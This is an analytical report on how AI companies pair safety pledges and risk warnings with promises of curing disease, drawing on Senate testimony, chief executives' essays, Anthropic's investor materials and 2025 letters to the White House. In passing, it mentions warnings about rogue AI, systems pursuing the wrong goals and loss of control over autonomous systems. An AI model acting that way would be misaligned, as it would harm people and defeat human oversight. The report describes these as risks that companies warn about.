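# How AI Companies Pair Safety Pledges with Promises of Medical and Scientific Benefit in Policy Advocacy

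## What the argument is and where companies make it

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) often warn governments that the technology could do serious harm and promise to handle it responsibly, while also predicting that it will help cure diseases and speed up scientific research. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, did this when he testified under oath to a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. According to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he spoke of building tools that could one day help with problems like climate change and curing cancer. He later told the senators that if the technology goes wrong, "it can go quite wrong".

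That morning, Altman also described OpenAI's precautions, including more than six months of testing GPT-4, then its newest model, before releasing it. He suggested to Congress that the government might require licenses and tests for AI models above some threshold of capability.

### The four parts

Altman's testimony therefore had four parts, and it helps to keep them separate because people check them in different ways.

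A benefit promise is a statement that AI will bring a medical or scientific gain, with or without a date or a condition. Altman's promise had no date, and he immediately added that OpenAI's current systems could not do such things. A risk warning is a statement that AI may cause harm. A safety pledge is a company's public commitment to test, limit, secure or report on its AI systems, usually without legal force. A request is anything a document asks a government to do, such as fund, permit, exempt, test or regulate. The pairing combines a benefit promise with a risk warning or a safety pledge in one argument to support a policy or the company's standing.

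Readers can compare a company's safety pledge with what it later did, and its promise of benefits with the drugs and discoveries that followed. They can read its policy requests directly. Its risk warnings are harder to check because, if the harm never comes, the warning may have been wrong or people may have acted on it.

Many documents contain only some parts of the argument. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, sat beside Altman at the same hearing, but her opening statement did not promise medical or scientific benefits. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), published two months after the hearing, contains the promise and the pledges but no request from the companies.

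| Document | Benefit promise | Risk warning | Safety pledge | Request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, Senate testimony, May 2023 | Tools that may one day help cure cancer | Significant harm to the world | Tests and outside review before each release | Licenses and tests above a capability threshold |
| Montgomery, opening statement, May 2023 | None | Bias, misinformation, misuse | An internal ethics board | Rules for particular uses, not for the technology itself |
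| Voluntary commitments, July 2023 | Cancer prevention | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, discrimination | Seven, on testing, security, reporting and research | None |

By this test, Altman's testimony and the commitments are both pairings. The commitments contained no requests, but they supported the companies' standing. Montgomery's statement is ordinary regulatory advocacy.

Altman also gave the senators a borderline example, Be My Eyes, a service that used GPT-4 to help visually impaired people find their way around. He was describing something people were already doing, which a listener could have verified that same day, whereas his cancer remark was a hope. The two came within a minute or so of each other, so the first can easily make the second seem more credible.

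The hearing also produced the main favorable and skeptical interpretations of the pairing. Senator Richard Durbin, who chaired the full committee, could not recall large companies ever coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". On the favorable interpretation, the warning is credible because a company that tells lawmakers its own product is dangerous speaks against its commercial interest, and a technology can be both dangerous and useful. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University and the third witness, was more skeptical. He said the big companies' preferred plan amounted to "Trust us", and he pointed to the money at stake and to OpenAI's drift from its original non-commercial mission.

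Altman's licensing proposal fits either reading. A license requirement would have bound OpenAI, but it would also have raised costs for smaller rivals. That is one route to regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the regulated industry more than the public. His motive can't be determined from the transcript, and it is probably the wrong thing to look for, since a self-interested proposal may still be a good one.

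### Who reads what

The same company writes differently for different readers.

The most formal channel is the request for information (RFI), a US agency's public call for comments before it makes a plan or rule. The officials who draft the plan read the answers, and so do journalists and policy analysts once the agency publishes them. Answers tend to contain many requests. Just Security, a law and policy journal, compared what OpenAI, Anthropic (the company behind the Claude models), Google and a number of think tanks and trade groups sent the White House in 2025. The common themes were energy, export controls, federal adoption of AI, copyright and state laws, and nearly all the answers expressed worry about China. Medicine was not a common theme. The comparison covers only a selection from a very large number of answers, but it is a reason not to assume that every company request relies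 on a promised cure.

Testimony has a smaller and more powerful audience. Senators swear in the witness, interrupt, and send written questions afterwards, as four of them did to Altman in 2023. The oath matters more for claims about the present, such as how long a company tested a model, than for promises of benefit, because a hope about the future is hard to state falsely.

Draft bills and draft orders circulate among legislative staff, officials and lobbyists, often well before the public sees them. The drafts consist almost entirely of requests, and companies make the arguments for them in meetings and covering notes. Companies also bargain over the details of these drafts. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, compares the final version of a June 2026 order with a draft from May. The draft gave the government up to 90 days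 with a new model before its developer shared it more widely. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the order President Trump signed set the period at 30.

Chief executives' essays reach the widest readership: the general public, the press, possible recruits, investors and legislators' staff. The author can develop both the hope and the fear at length without being cross-examined.

Securities law shapes what companies tell investors in share-sale documents. A company that offers shares to the US public has to disclose the material risks of its business and may be liable for misleading statements. A risk warning in a prospectus is therefore weaker evidence of candor than the same warning in an essay, because the company's lawyers would have insisted on it anyway. A promise of benefits is, if anything, slightly stronger evidence when it appears in a prospectus, since a careless one could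 cost the company money.

### The US policy setting

Much of the argument in these channels concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The term is imprecise, and officials have had to invent working definitions. Another Just Security article calls it tech jargon with a "sketchy origin story". Companies have written safety frameworks, in which each company sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic and OpenAI each published one in late 2023, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, followed in 2024.

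The policy these companies were trying to influence changed direction more than once:

- July 2023. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Seven of the eight are safety pledges, for instance to test systems before release and to protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. The eighth is to build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges. The law firm behind Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) cautioned clients that binding rules would take time.
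- October 2023. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which among much else made developers of the largest models report safety test results to the government.
- January 2025. President Trump revoked that order on his first day in office. Three days later he signed the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in which he told officials to find and undo actions under Biden's order that stood in the way of US "global AI dominance", and to write an AI Action Plan within 180 days.
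- February and March 2025. The White House science office asked the public what the plan should contain. The collection on the government's research-coordination site, NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information*, holds 10,068 responses, after staff took out duplicates and irrelevant submissions. The plan came out that July.
- June 2026. Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He told agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government early access to their most capable models.

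The 2026 order is narrower than many summaries suggest. The director of the National Security Agency decides which systems are "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their cyber capabilities. The tests don't cover dangerous biology, which the 2023 commitments named. The access period is up to 30 days before the developer plans to release a model to other trusted partners, which may be well before public release, though trade press such as PPC Land (2026) described it as 30 days before public release. Trump also wrote into the order that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory license.

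Official documents have also stopped mentioning cures. The 2023 fact sheet mentions cancer prevention. The January 2025 order refers to human flourishing, competitiveness and national security, and the 2026 order touches on medicine only when it describes rural hospitals as needing protection from hackers.

Companies are cooperating with the new system although nobody has formally required them to, and how voluntary it is remains in dispute. Within days of the order, the government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's new model Claude Fable 5, an episode that the Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, called chaotic. The model came back on 1 July. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that on 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to entities the government had vetted. *The Trump Administration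 Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the system amounts to licensing in practice. The Just Security article on the order argues that courts would quickly stop any real permit scheme that had no basis in statute.

It is also hard for outsiders to judge, because the framework is secret. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that officials finished it by their August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites sources who said that the framework covers only closed models, those whose weights the developer keeps to itself, and does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that in November the administration declined to give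 key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them. So three of the companies whose public arguments are discussed here also had a private channel, and what they said in it is not on the record.

Congress has been debating preemption, which means federal law overriding state laws on the same subject. OpenAI and Google had both asked for it in the 2025 consultation, arguing that a patchwork of state rules would slow American companies down. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would preempt state laws for three years, which a safety group criticized as too weak on the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would also override state AI laws, but would impose a duty of care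 on AI firms and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). After the November midterms, Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thought a federal standard was possible, along with tougher oversight and closer ties to Europe.

### Europe and the United Kingdom

European companies and lobbyists face a different situation because the European Union has a statute, the AI Act, so arguments there tend to be about how to apply or soften existing rules. DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony* noted that two committees of the European Parliament had just backed a draft of the Act when Altman testified in May 2023. It entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for makers of general-purpose models began to apply a year later. Access to particular models still takes negotiation. The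 day before Trump signed his June 2026 order, the European Commission confirmed an agreement with Anthropic on access to its Mythos model, according to PPC Land. Britain's approach is closer to the American one. It hosted the first international AI safety summit in November 2023, set up a government institute to test models, largely with the companies' consent, and has not passed a general AI law. A safety pledge probably carries more weight in Britain or the United States than in the European Union, where some of what companies pledge is already a legal duty.

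### Three questions

Whether the pairing persuades officials, whether companies keep their pledges, and whether the benefits arrive are separate questions. A company could keep every pledge and cure nothing, or produce a useful drug while quietly dropping its safety tests. Legislators might be unpersuaded in either case.

The first question is the hardest to answer, as the 2023 hearing shows. Before Altman spoke, Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, mentioned "curing cancer" in his opening statement, and Durbin talked about drug companies finding new treatments. Altman may not have persuaded them of anything new. His request also made little progress in its original form. Congress passed no licensing law, and three years later Trump's order expressly disclaimed one.

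Altman had changed his emphasis by May 2025, when he returned to the Senate for a hearing on competition with China. Fortune (2025) reported that he mainly urged senators not to let ill-considered regulation slow American AI down. Judging whether the argument works therefore requires knowing which request it supported at the time.

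## How chief executives' essays and investor letters join the two claims

Altman told the Senate his hope and his fear about AI within minutes of each other but left the senators to connect them. Chief executives have room to make that connection themselves in essays, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei has done so at the greatest length. His *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) is mostly about AI's potential benefits, and *The Adolescence of Technology* (26 January 2026) is about its risks. Altman has published two shorter essays on his own blog, *The Intelligence Age* (2024) and *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025).

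| Essay | Benefit promise | Date and condition | Risk warning | What the author wants from readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, September 2024 | Shared prosperity, help with health care, new physics | The next couple of decades, if computing gets cheap and the gains spread | Upheaval in jobs | Support for more chips, power and data centers |
| Amodei, October 2024 | An end to most diseases | 5 to 10 years after "powerful AI" arrives, if everything goes right | Mostly left for other occasions; AI may favor autocrats | Hope as a reason to work on the risks; a lead for democracies |
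| Altman, June 2025 | Much faster science | New insights from AI in 2026, huge ones by 2035, if developers solve the safety problems | Systems that pursue the wrong goals; whole classes of jobs lost | Confidence that people will adapt; a debate about limits |
| Amodei, January 2026 | A century of progress in a decade | No fixed date; powerful AI perhaps within 1 to 2 years | Rogue AI, bioweapons, dictatorship, mass unemployment | Transparency laws, chip export controls, higher taxes |

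### How Amodei fits a century into a decade

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei measures how long his promised benefits would take from the point when "powerful AI" exists. He defines this as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought it might come as early as 2026 and might take much longer, so his promise has no calendar date.

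Amodei then asks how much more intelligence would help. It would do little for a laboratory that is waiting for cells to grow, just as more pilots would do little for an air force that has run out of planes. Cell cultures take days or weeks, animal experiments take months, and human trials often take years. Biological data are also noisy. Amodei recalls that when he worked on measuring proteins, the measurements did not show which types of cells the proteins had come from. The body is so complex that it is hard to predict the effects of changing one part of it. He grants that curing cancer may take some minimum time that no amount of intelligence can shorten.

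Amodei argues that AI could get around these limits by acting as a virtual biologist that designs experiments, directs lab robots or human staff to run them, and invents new methods of measurement. Many biologists instead expect AI to analyze data, and they object that it can't make bad data good. Amodei also claims that a tiny number of discoveries, about one a year, produce more than half of all progress in biology. His examples include the gene-editing technique CRISPR, genome sequencing and mRNA vaccines.

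He thinks such discoveries depend mainly on talent, since the same few people often make several of them. Many could have come earlier. Scientists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could be used for general gene editing. Successful projects are often small and poorly funded, and many could run at once because most don't depend on one another. He therefore guesses that powerful AI could make the discoveries at least ten times as fast. He doubts that 100 years of progress could happen in one year, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

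Ten times the speed for five to ten years gives 50 to 100 years of progress. The step that is harder to justify is his claim that "everything else in biology and medicine mostly follows from" these discoveries. Suppose they account for half of progress, and the other half (routine lab work, manufacturing, recruiting patients) keeps its old pace. If the two halves add up, biology runs at 5.5 times its old speed and a decade yields 55 years of progress, which is still within his range. If every treatment has to pass through both halves in turn, the speed less than doubles and a decade yields about 18 years of progress.

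Amodei blames much of the slowness of clinical trials on weak drugs. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months, and researchers need huge trials to detect an effect that small. Drugs that work very well get through faster. The COVID vaccines took nine months, and he thinks regulators should have managed it in about two. He expects trials to take roughly a year per drug, with a few attempts at each. The vaccines are a favorable example, though, because people catch the disease quickly in a pandemic, so trials produce results sooner. Amodei himself says that aging plays out over decades, and that people might double the human lifespan without knowing it within the period he describes.

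His disease forecasts also rely on trends. Cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year, so he reasons that humanity is already on course to eliminate most cancer this century and that AI would speed this up. He thinks a reduction of 95% or more is possible. At 2% a year, however, the death rate would fall by about 87% in a century, and a 95% reduction would take nearly 150 years. He says the list has no rigorous method behind it and will "almost certainly prove wrong in the details". He is less sure about access than about invention, and guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits would reach the poorest countries within five to ten years.

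### The same biology as a danger

In the 2026 essay, Amodei asks readers to imagine advising a government on national security when 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel laureate, appear somewhere in the world around 2027. The newcomers might be hostile. Terrorists might hire them, or a dictator or a company might use them to seize power. Even peaceful newcomers could leave a large part of the workforce unemployed, and the speed of change might cause unforeseen harm.

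Of the destructive uses of AI, he worries most about biological weapons. He fears that a model could coach an unskilled person through making one over weeks or months, much as a help desk would. He writes that by mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested models were already giving real help in several relevant areas, "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success". Anthropic added filters that block such answers, and in some models these filters account for close to 5% of running costs.

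A model that can help someone make a biological weapon could also coach a graduate student through making a vaccine. That is the best reason for pairing the two claims. In biology, at least, a company that talked only about cures or only about weapons would leave out something true.

Amodei sees risks even in the progress he promises. He begins his last group of risks with his promise of a century of progress in a decade, and worries there about people who live much longer or who alter their own intelligence and become unstable.

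He calls stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable" because the method for building it is simple, another company would build it nearly as fast if one stopped, and authoritarian governments would carry on if the democracies paused. Instead, he wants the United States to deny China advanced chips, which he thinks would give democracies a few years to build more carefully. He also wants laws that make the largest developers disclose their safety practices but exempt smaller firms, and he supports compulsory screening of orders for synthetic genes. He bases these requests on the dangers of AI and says little about whether any of them would speed up or delay cures.

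Reviewers disagreed about how far to trust Amodei. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, thought the remedies more worth reading than the warnings. Quartz described the warning as "delivered from a podium built out of venture capital". Amodei had partly anticipated this criticism. He lists AI companies among the actors who might misuse AI to gain power, behind China, democracies and undemocratic countries with large data centers, and he doubts that ordinary corporate governance can restrain these companies. Chief executives rarely write this about their own industry, and it counts in favor of Amodei's sincerity, but it doesn't settle whether his proposals would restrain Anthropic.

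### Altman and Hassabis

Altman offers more predictions and fewer arguments. In *The Intelligence Age* he wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI vastly smarter than people, might be possible "in a few thousand days", though it might take longer. Futurism pointed out that "a few thousand" could mean 2,000 to 8,000 days, which puts the date between 2030 and 2046. The medical promise was vague too. The Decoder's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman predicts "Intelligence Age" will bring "next leap in prosperity"* mentions help with health care and, eventually, discoveries that AI systems make on their own. In *An AI Call to Arms*, Siegler wondered about the essay's timing, since OpenAI was then raising more than $6 billion.

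In February 2025, Altman (2025) wrote on his blog that people could now imagine a world "where we cure all diseases". In *The Gentle Singularity*, published that June, he was more careful about medicine and more specific about dates. He expected systems that reach new insights in 2026 and perhaps useful robots in 2027, and he suggested that researchers might one day do a decade's work in a year or even a month. He also wrote that developers should first solve the alignment problem, which means getting AI systems to act on what people really want over the long term, and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. But the essay opens with the claim that "the takeoff has started". If so, developers are already building superintelligence before they have solved the alignment problem.

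Readers noticed the soothing tone of Sam Altman's "gentle singularity" essay. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, from the newsletter Faster, Please, favors rapid progress but calls Altman "hardly a disinterested observer" who wants to persuade as well as inform. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, thanked Altman for publishing his thoughts but objected that he was telling people everything would be fine when by default it clearly would not be.

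In September 2025 Altman promised benefits without the warning, to make the case for building data centers. In a post called "Abundant Intelligence" he wrote that with 10 gigawatts of computing, roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors, AI might work out how to cure cancer, or might instead tutor every student on earth. Nobody would want to choose between them, he wrote, "so let's go build". He did not explain why curing cancer would take 10 gigawatts. He also wanted OpenAI to reach a point where it could add a gigawatt every week, a rate at which 10 gigawatts would take ten weeks to build.

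Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, made his best-known promise in an interview. He told the CBS program *60 Minutes* in April 2025 that an end to disease was within reach, perhaps within the next decade or so. He also worried about people using AI for harm and about whether developers could keep control of more autonomous systems, but he didn't make the hope and the worries depend on each other. His promise also has some funding behind it. Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company he founded within Google's parent company, recently raised $2.1 billion, according to *AI turns to health care for an image fix* (Bettelheim, 2026).

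### Three ways of joining the claims

The simplest way to join the two claims is to offer the benefit as a reason to accept the risk. Altman came closest to this in *The Intelligence Age*, where he conceded that the story would not be entirely positive but argued that the upside was so great that people owed it to themselves to find a way through the risks. This reasoning is sound only if the benefit depends on taking that particular risk. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, helps biologists but can do little else. If specialized programs like it could deliver most of the cures, the public would have little medical reason to accept dangerous general-purpose models. Amodei would answer that the great acceleration comes from an AI that runs the whole research process, which a specialized tool can't do. This is probably the most important factual disagreement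 behind the argument, and his essay gives reasons for his side but no way to test it.

Amodei usually makes safety the condition of the benefit. In the 2024 essay he calls the risks "the only thing standing between us and" a fundamentally positive future. People who want strict regulation can accept this claim as easily as people who want none, because it doesn't specify how much safety is enough or who should provide it. The claim is also hard to disprove, because if the cures never come, a company can say that the world mishandled the technology. Safety is at most a necessary condition, since a perfectly harmless AI might still cure nothing.

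A company may also present the benefit as a reason why it, as the careful company, should lead. This argument assumes that someone will build powerful AI soon whatever any one company does, a premise Amodei defends at length. It also assumes that the company is more careful than its rivals and that its presence doesn't speed up the race. Anthropic's costly filters and its support for transparency laws that bind it but exempt smaller rivals are some evidence of care. But Amodei admits that commercial competition will make it increasingly hard to focus on the risks, and Anthropic is one of the main competitors. Altman and Hassabis could make the same argument for their own companies.

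The medical promise adds little to the case for one company over another. Amodei wrote in 2024 that he usually talks about risks because market forces will deliver many of the benefits anyway, whereas people's choices can change the risks. If he is right, the cures will come from whichever company leads, and the only reason to prefer one is its safety record. His explanation also weakens the case for using cures to justify a subsidy or an exemption, since the benefits would arrive without either.

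He does find one political use for the benefits, proposing that a coalition of democracies get ahead in AI and offer them to other countries in return for support. He compares this to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American program that shared civilian nuclear technology. The proposal fits poorly with his statement, earlier in the same essay, that it would be a "terrible moral failure" if AI did little to help the developing world, because countries that declined the bargain would have sick people too.

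### "The thing that will work is actually curing cancer"

In 2024 Amodei wrote that AI companies that talk about amazing benefits can come across as propagandists, and that it is bad for the soul to spend too much time "talking your book", a trader's phrase for promoting what one already owns.

In a post on X on 15 August 2026, Amodei wrote that the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including Anthropic, was that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*). He added that saying AI will cure cancer had become "more a cliché than it is inspiring", that most people thought it deceptive, and that only an actual cure would change their minds.

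He did not accept that his warnings had soured the public, and he cited *Machines of Loving Grace* as evidence that he had not dwelt too much on the dangers. He blamed a decades-old distrust of corporations. The essay does make the optimistic case at length, but in it he also said that he and Anthropic had not talked much about the benefits and would probably continue to talk mostly about risks, so it was fair for a reader to remember mainly the warnings.

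An OpenAI employee replied that the pharmaceutical industry constantly produces advances, yet people trust it less than almost any other industry. She wrote that the public would also judge AI companies on prices, access, lobbying, secrecy and who ends up with the power. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI and a frequent critic of Anthropic's warnings, thought the answer was to make AI widely available, which is awkward for Anthropic because it does not release its model weights. Both were saying that Amodei had mistaken a problem of trust for a problem of results. The drug industry is strong evidence that cures alone don't earn trust, but it doesn't show whether cures are necessary, and Amodei may well be right that more promises won't help.

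Some observers think AI companies are turning to medicine partly to repair the industry's image. By mid-2026 Americans were objecting to data centers, electricity bills and lost jobs, and Bettelheim describes health care as one way for the companies to change the subject. Lloyd Price, who advises on mergers in digital health, called it "a bit of a hearts-and-minds play" that also gave the companies a new source of revenue. Bettelheim also cites a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic was using talk of a bigger push into biology to reassure investors before its share sale.

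This motive explains the emphasis of 2026 better than it explains the promise itself, which Altman was already making in 2023, well before most of the anger about data centers. It also doesn't make the research fake. Nvidia and the drug company Eli Lilly are building a $1 billion drug-discovery laboratory, which is a lot to spend just for appearances. But the motive is a reason to look at drugs and trial results and to give little weight to announcements.

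### The pairing as a sales pitch

Three months after calling the cancer promise a cliché, Amodei repeated it to investors and added a deadline. Anthropic began marketing its first public share sale on 10 November 2026 with a "roadshow" video. Constantin (2026), in *Doctors push back on Amodei's claim AI will end cancer within a decade*, quotes him as saying that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness "will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade".

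The founders were more cautious in writing. In their letter to investors, which Anthropic first published with its filing for the sale, the seven co-founders wrote that AI could "bring cures for major diseases within reach" and wrote of "potentially curing" a list of diseases that included cancer and the major infections. They also described current uses of Anthropic's work, such as cutting the time it takes to write a clinical trial report "from months to minutes", which does not shorten the trial itself. As with Altman's example of Be My Eyes in 2023, the letter puts a modest claim that customers can check close to an enormous one that nobody can check.

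Anthropic produced the letter and the video to persuade people to buy its shares, and the founders ask no government for anything in the passages on medicine. Both are useful evidence of what the company thinks investors want to hear. Securities law makes careless claims in them risky, but it is harder to sue over an opinion that begins with "I think" than over a statement of fact.

The promise has changed since 2024. In the essay, Amodei put his list of medical advances 7 to 12 years away if AI developed on an aggressive timeline, which meant between late 2031 and late 2036. The deadline in the video falls at the end of that range, but the aggressive scenario is now the plain forecast, stated without the condition that powerful AI arrive first. The promise for heart disease is also stronger than in 2024, when he expected "improved treatment". For Alzheimer's he expected prevention then,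 and warned that existing damage might be very hard to reverse. Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, called the new ten-year claim impossible.

In the next sentence of the video, Amodei makes the benefit conditional, saying humanity can have "an age of miracles" "if we do this right". He then presents safety as a commercial advantage, saying a developer that handles the dangers well will earn "the license to operate that society trusts". Mining companies popularized the phrase "license to operate" in the 1990s to describe the consent a mine needs from the people who live around it. Amodei's pitch ties the investor's return to the benefit, the condition and the company's care.

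This argument is reasonable if customers and governments punish careless companies, because investors who want profits should then also want caution, and Anthropic will find it easier to pay for safety work. But the public can only base its trust on what it sees, so a company can lose that trust because of a rival's accident, or keep it while cutting corners in private. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. McQue (2026), in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, reported critics' view that the sale would test Anthropic's commitment to put safety ahead of commercial success.

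## What companies tell governments, and what they ask for in return

When companies write to US agencies, they ask for permits, contracts, tests and protection from state laws. Their arguments are quite different from those their chief executives make in essays and investor videos.

Most of the letters were responses to a February 2025 request about the AI Action Plan from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). According to NITRD, OSTP wanted ideas that would sustain American dominance in AI and keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering companies. Anthropic (2025) replied on 6 March, and Christopher Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, replied on 13 March. Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) is also dated 13 March. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response* (2025) followed a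 day later. The Forum is a nonprofit through which the largest developers work on safety. Its members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

OpenAI wrote to the same office twice more that year. In September OSTP (2025) asked which regulatory reforms would promote AI, and Lehane (2025) replied for OpenAI on 27 October. In December Chan Park, who runs OpenAI's policy work in the United States and Canada, sent a letter about science (Park, 2025, *Strengthening American Scientific Innovation with AI*). Two later OpenAI documents were not addressed to any agency: *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), a 13-page paper from April, and a list of policy priorities posted in June (OpenAI, 2026).

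| Document | Benefit promised | Evidence offered | Risk admitted | Pledge | Request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Prosperity, better public services | Its own forecasts and test results | Help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, theft of models | Nothing new; cites past voluntary tests | Government testing, tighter chip exports, 50 gigawatts of power |
| Lehane for OpenAI, March 2025 | Productivity, prosperity, freedom | Falling prices, user numbers | Mainly Chinese models; weapons and cyber risks in brief | Voluntary cooperation, in exchange for relief from state laws | Preemption, copyright protection, power lines, contracts |
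| Google, March 2025 | Better health care, faster science | A Nobel Prize, a consultancy's estimate, its own blog | Misuse, weapons and cyber risks | Nothing specific | Preemption, voluntary tests, access to data, energy |
| Frontier Model Forum, March 2025 | "Transformative" benefits, unspecified | None | Weapons, advanced cyberattacks | Its members' joint safety work | Research on testing, voluntary tests by government experts |
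| Lehane for OpenAI, October 2025 | Jobs, growth, cheaper energy | Internal and commissioned studies | Weapons, child exploitation | No new safety pledge; data centers and training | 100 gigawatts a year, preemption for companies that work with testers |
| Park for OpenAI, December 2025 | New medicines, faster research | Four research cases, a survey | None | None | Federally funded access to models, data centers, a bigger grid |
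| OpenAI, April 2026 | Shared wealth, faster discovery | Historical parallels | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, runaway AI, inequality | Research grants and discussions | Twenty ideas, from a public wealth fund to audits |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | Opportunity for everyone | User figures | Weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | To pay its own way on energy | Required federal evaluations, then preemption |

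Of the eight documents, only Google's filing and OpenAI's April 2026 paper clearly pair safety with medical or scientific benefits. New safety pledges are even rarer. Two years after the White House commitments, companies mostly pointed to tests they had already done, and OpenAI offered to cooperate on testing but asked for something in return.

### Biological weapons, chips and China

In its letter to officials, Anthropic said that "powerful AI", which Amodei defines as AI with Nobel-level intellect, could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027. It also borrowed his image of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and cited his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* in a footnote. Much of that essay is about diseases, but the letter doesn't mention them. It discusses health care only in terms of better service at the Department of Veterans Affairs and faster paperwork at the health department.

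Anthropic instead raised biology as a warning. It said Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its newest model, had shown "concerning improvements" in helping with parts of biological weapons development. Anthropic had found this in its own tests and confirmed it in voluntary exercises with US and British government institutes. It had also tested R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek had just made free to download. R1 answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the questioner was plainly malicious.

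Following from that warning, Anthropic mainly asked that the government be able to check such results for itself. It wanted the government to keep the AI Safety Institute (the federal body that tested models), have the standards agency NIST design tests with the security agencies, and provide classified computers and expert staff. It did not yet ask for mandatory testing. It wrote that the government should require developers to test if there was evidence of critical risks to national security, but that officials first needed the means to gather that evidence. Officials can judge this argument without taking a view on AI's promised medical benefits.

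The warning offers less support for the other requests. Anthropic wanted the government to stop sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China, and to lower the limit of 1,700 chips, or about $40 million, under which some countries could order chips without a review. These measures would slow down hostile governments, but also Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

Anthropic also asked for more electricity. It expected that training a single frontier model would draw about 5 gigawatts by 2027, and it suggested a national target of 50 additional gigawatts for the AI industry by that year. Without the power, it argued, developers might move abroad, where thieves or foreign governments could more easily get at their models. Anthropic was very worried about the next two years of AI, yet it wanted the power to get there faster. Its reason must be Amodei's premise that somebody will build these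 systems anyway, which Anthropic stated to the officials as a fact and didn't defend.

Lehane used China to support almost everything in his March letter. He argued that state laws would burden American companies more than Chinese ones, because states can't easily enforce them in China. He wanted the government to protect fair use, the copyright doctrine that allows some copying without permission, and warned that if Chinese developers could train on everything and Americans couldn't, the race was "effectively over". He also said that money America failed to attract for data centers would go to projects backed by the Chinese Communist Party. The 15-page letter mentions health care twice, once in a list that closes the copyright proposals and once in a list in the standard paragraph about OpenAI at the end.

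Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* pointed out that OpenAI and Meta both invoked DeepSeek to justify policies they already wanted. The dates support this in OpenAI's case. Lehane wrote that his proposals came from the company's economic blueprint, *AI in America* (2025), dated 13 January, a week before DeepSeek released R1. DeepSeek may still strengthen the case for these policies, but it wasn't the original reason for them.

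Meta's reliance on DeepSeek to make its case also suggests that the security argument was popular well beyond the companies best known for warning about AI. The Frontier Model Forum's letter is the closest thing Meta, Microsoft and their rivals have to a common position. It covers weapons, cyberattacks and the immature science of testing, with one sentence about AI's potential to benefit society and nothing about medicine.

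### How often medicine comes up

These five letters, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI sent to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in 2025, total 58 pages and do not contain the words "cancer", "disease" or "cure". OpenAI's Sam Altman had used the phrase "cure all diseases" on his blog a month before his colleague Chris Lehane's first letter.

Google gave health the most prominent place. It says in its opening sentence that AI can already "revolutionize healthcare" and accelerate scientific discovery, and it put the same claim near the top of the public summary on its blog. Its references included the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, which is stronger evidence of a scientific benefit than any other company offered. Google used the promised benefits to counter concerns about risk, complaining that policymakers had for too long paid "disproportionate attention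 to the risks" and ignored the harm bad regulation does. After the first page, Google barely mentions health care except in an example about regulation that treats AI in an emergency room as risky and autocorrect as harmless.

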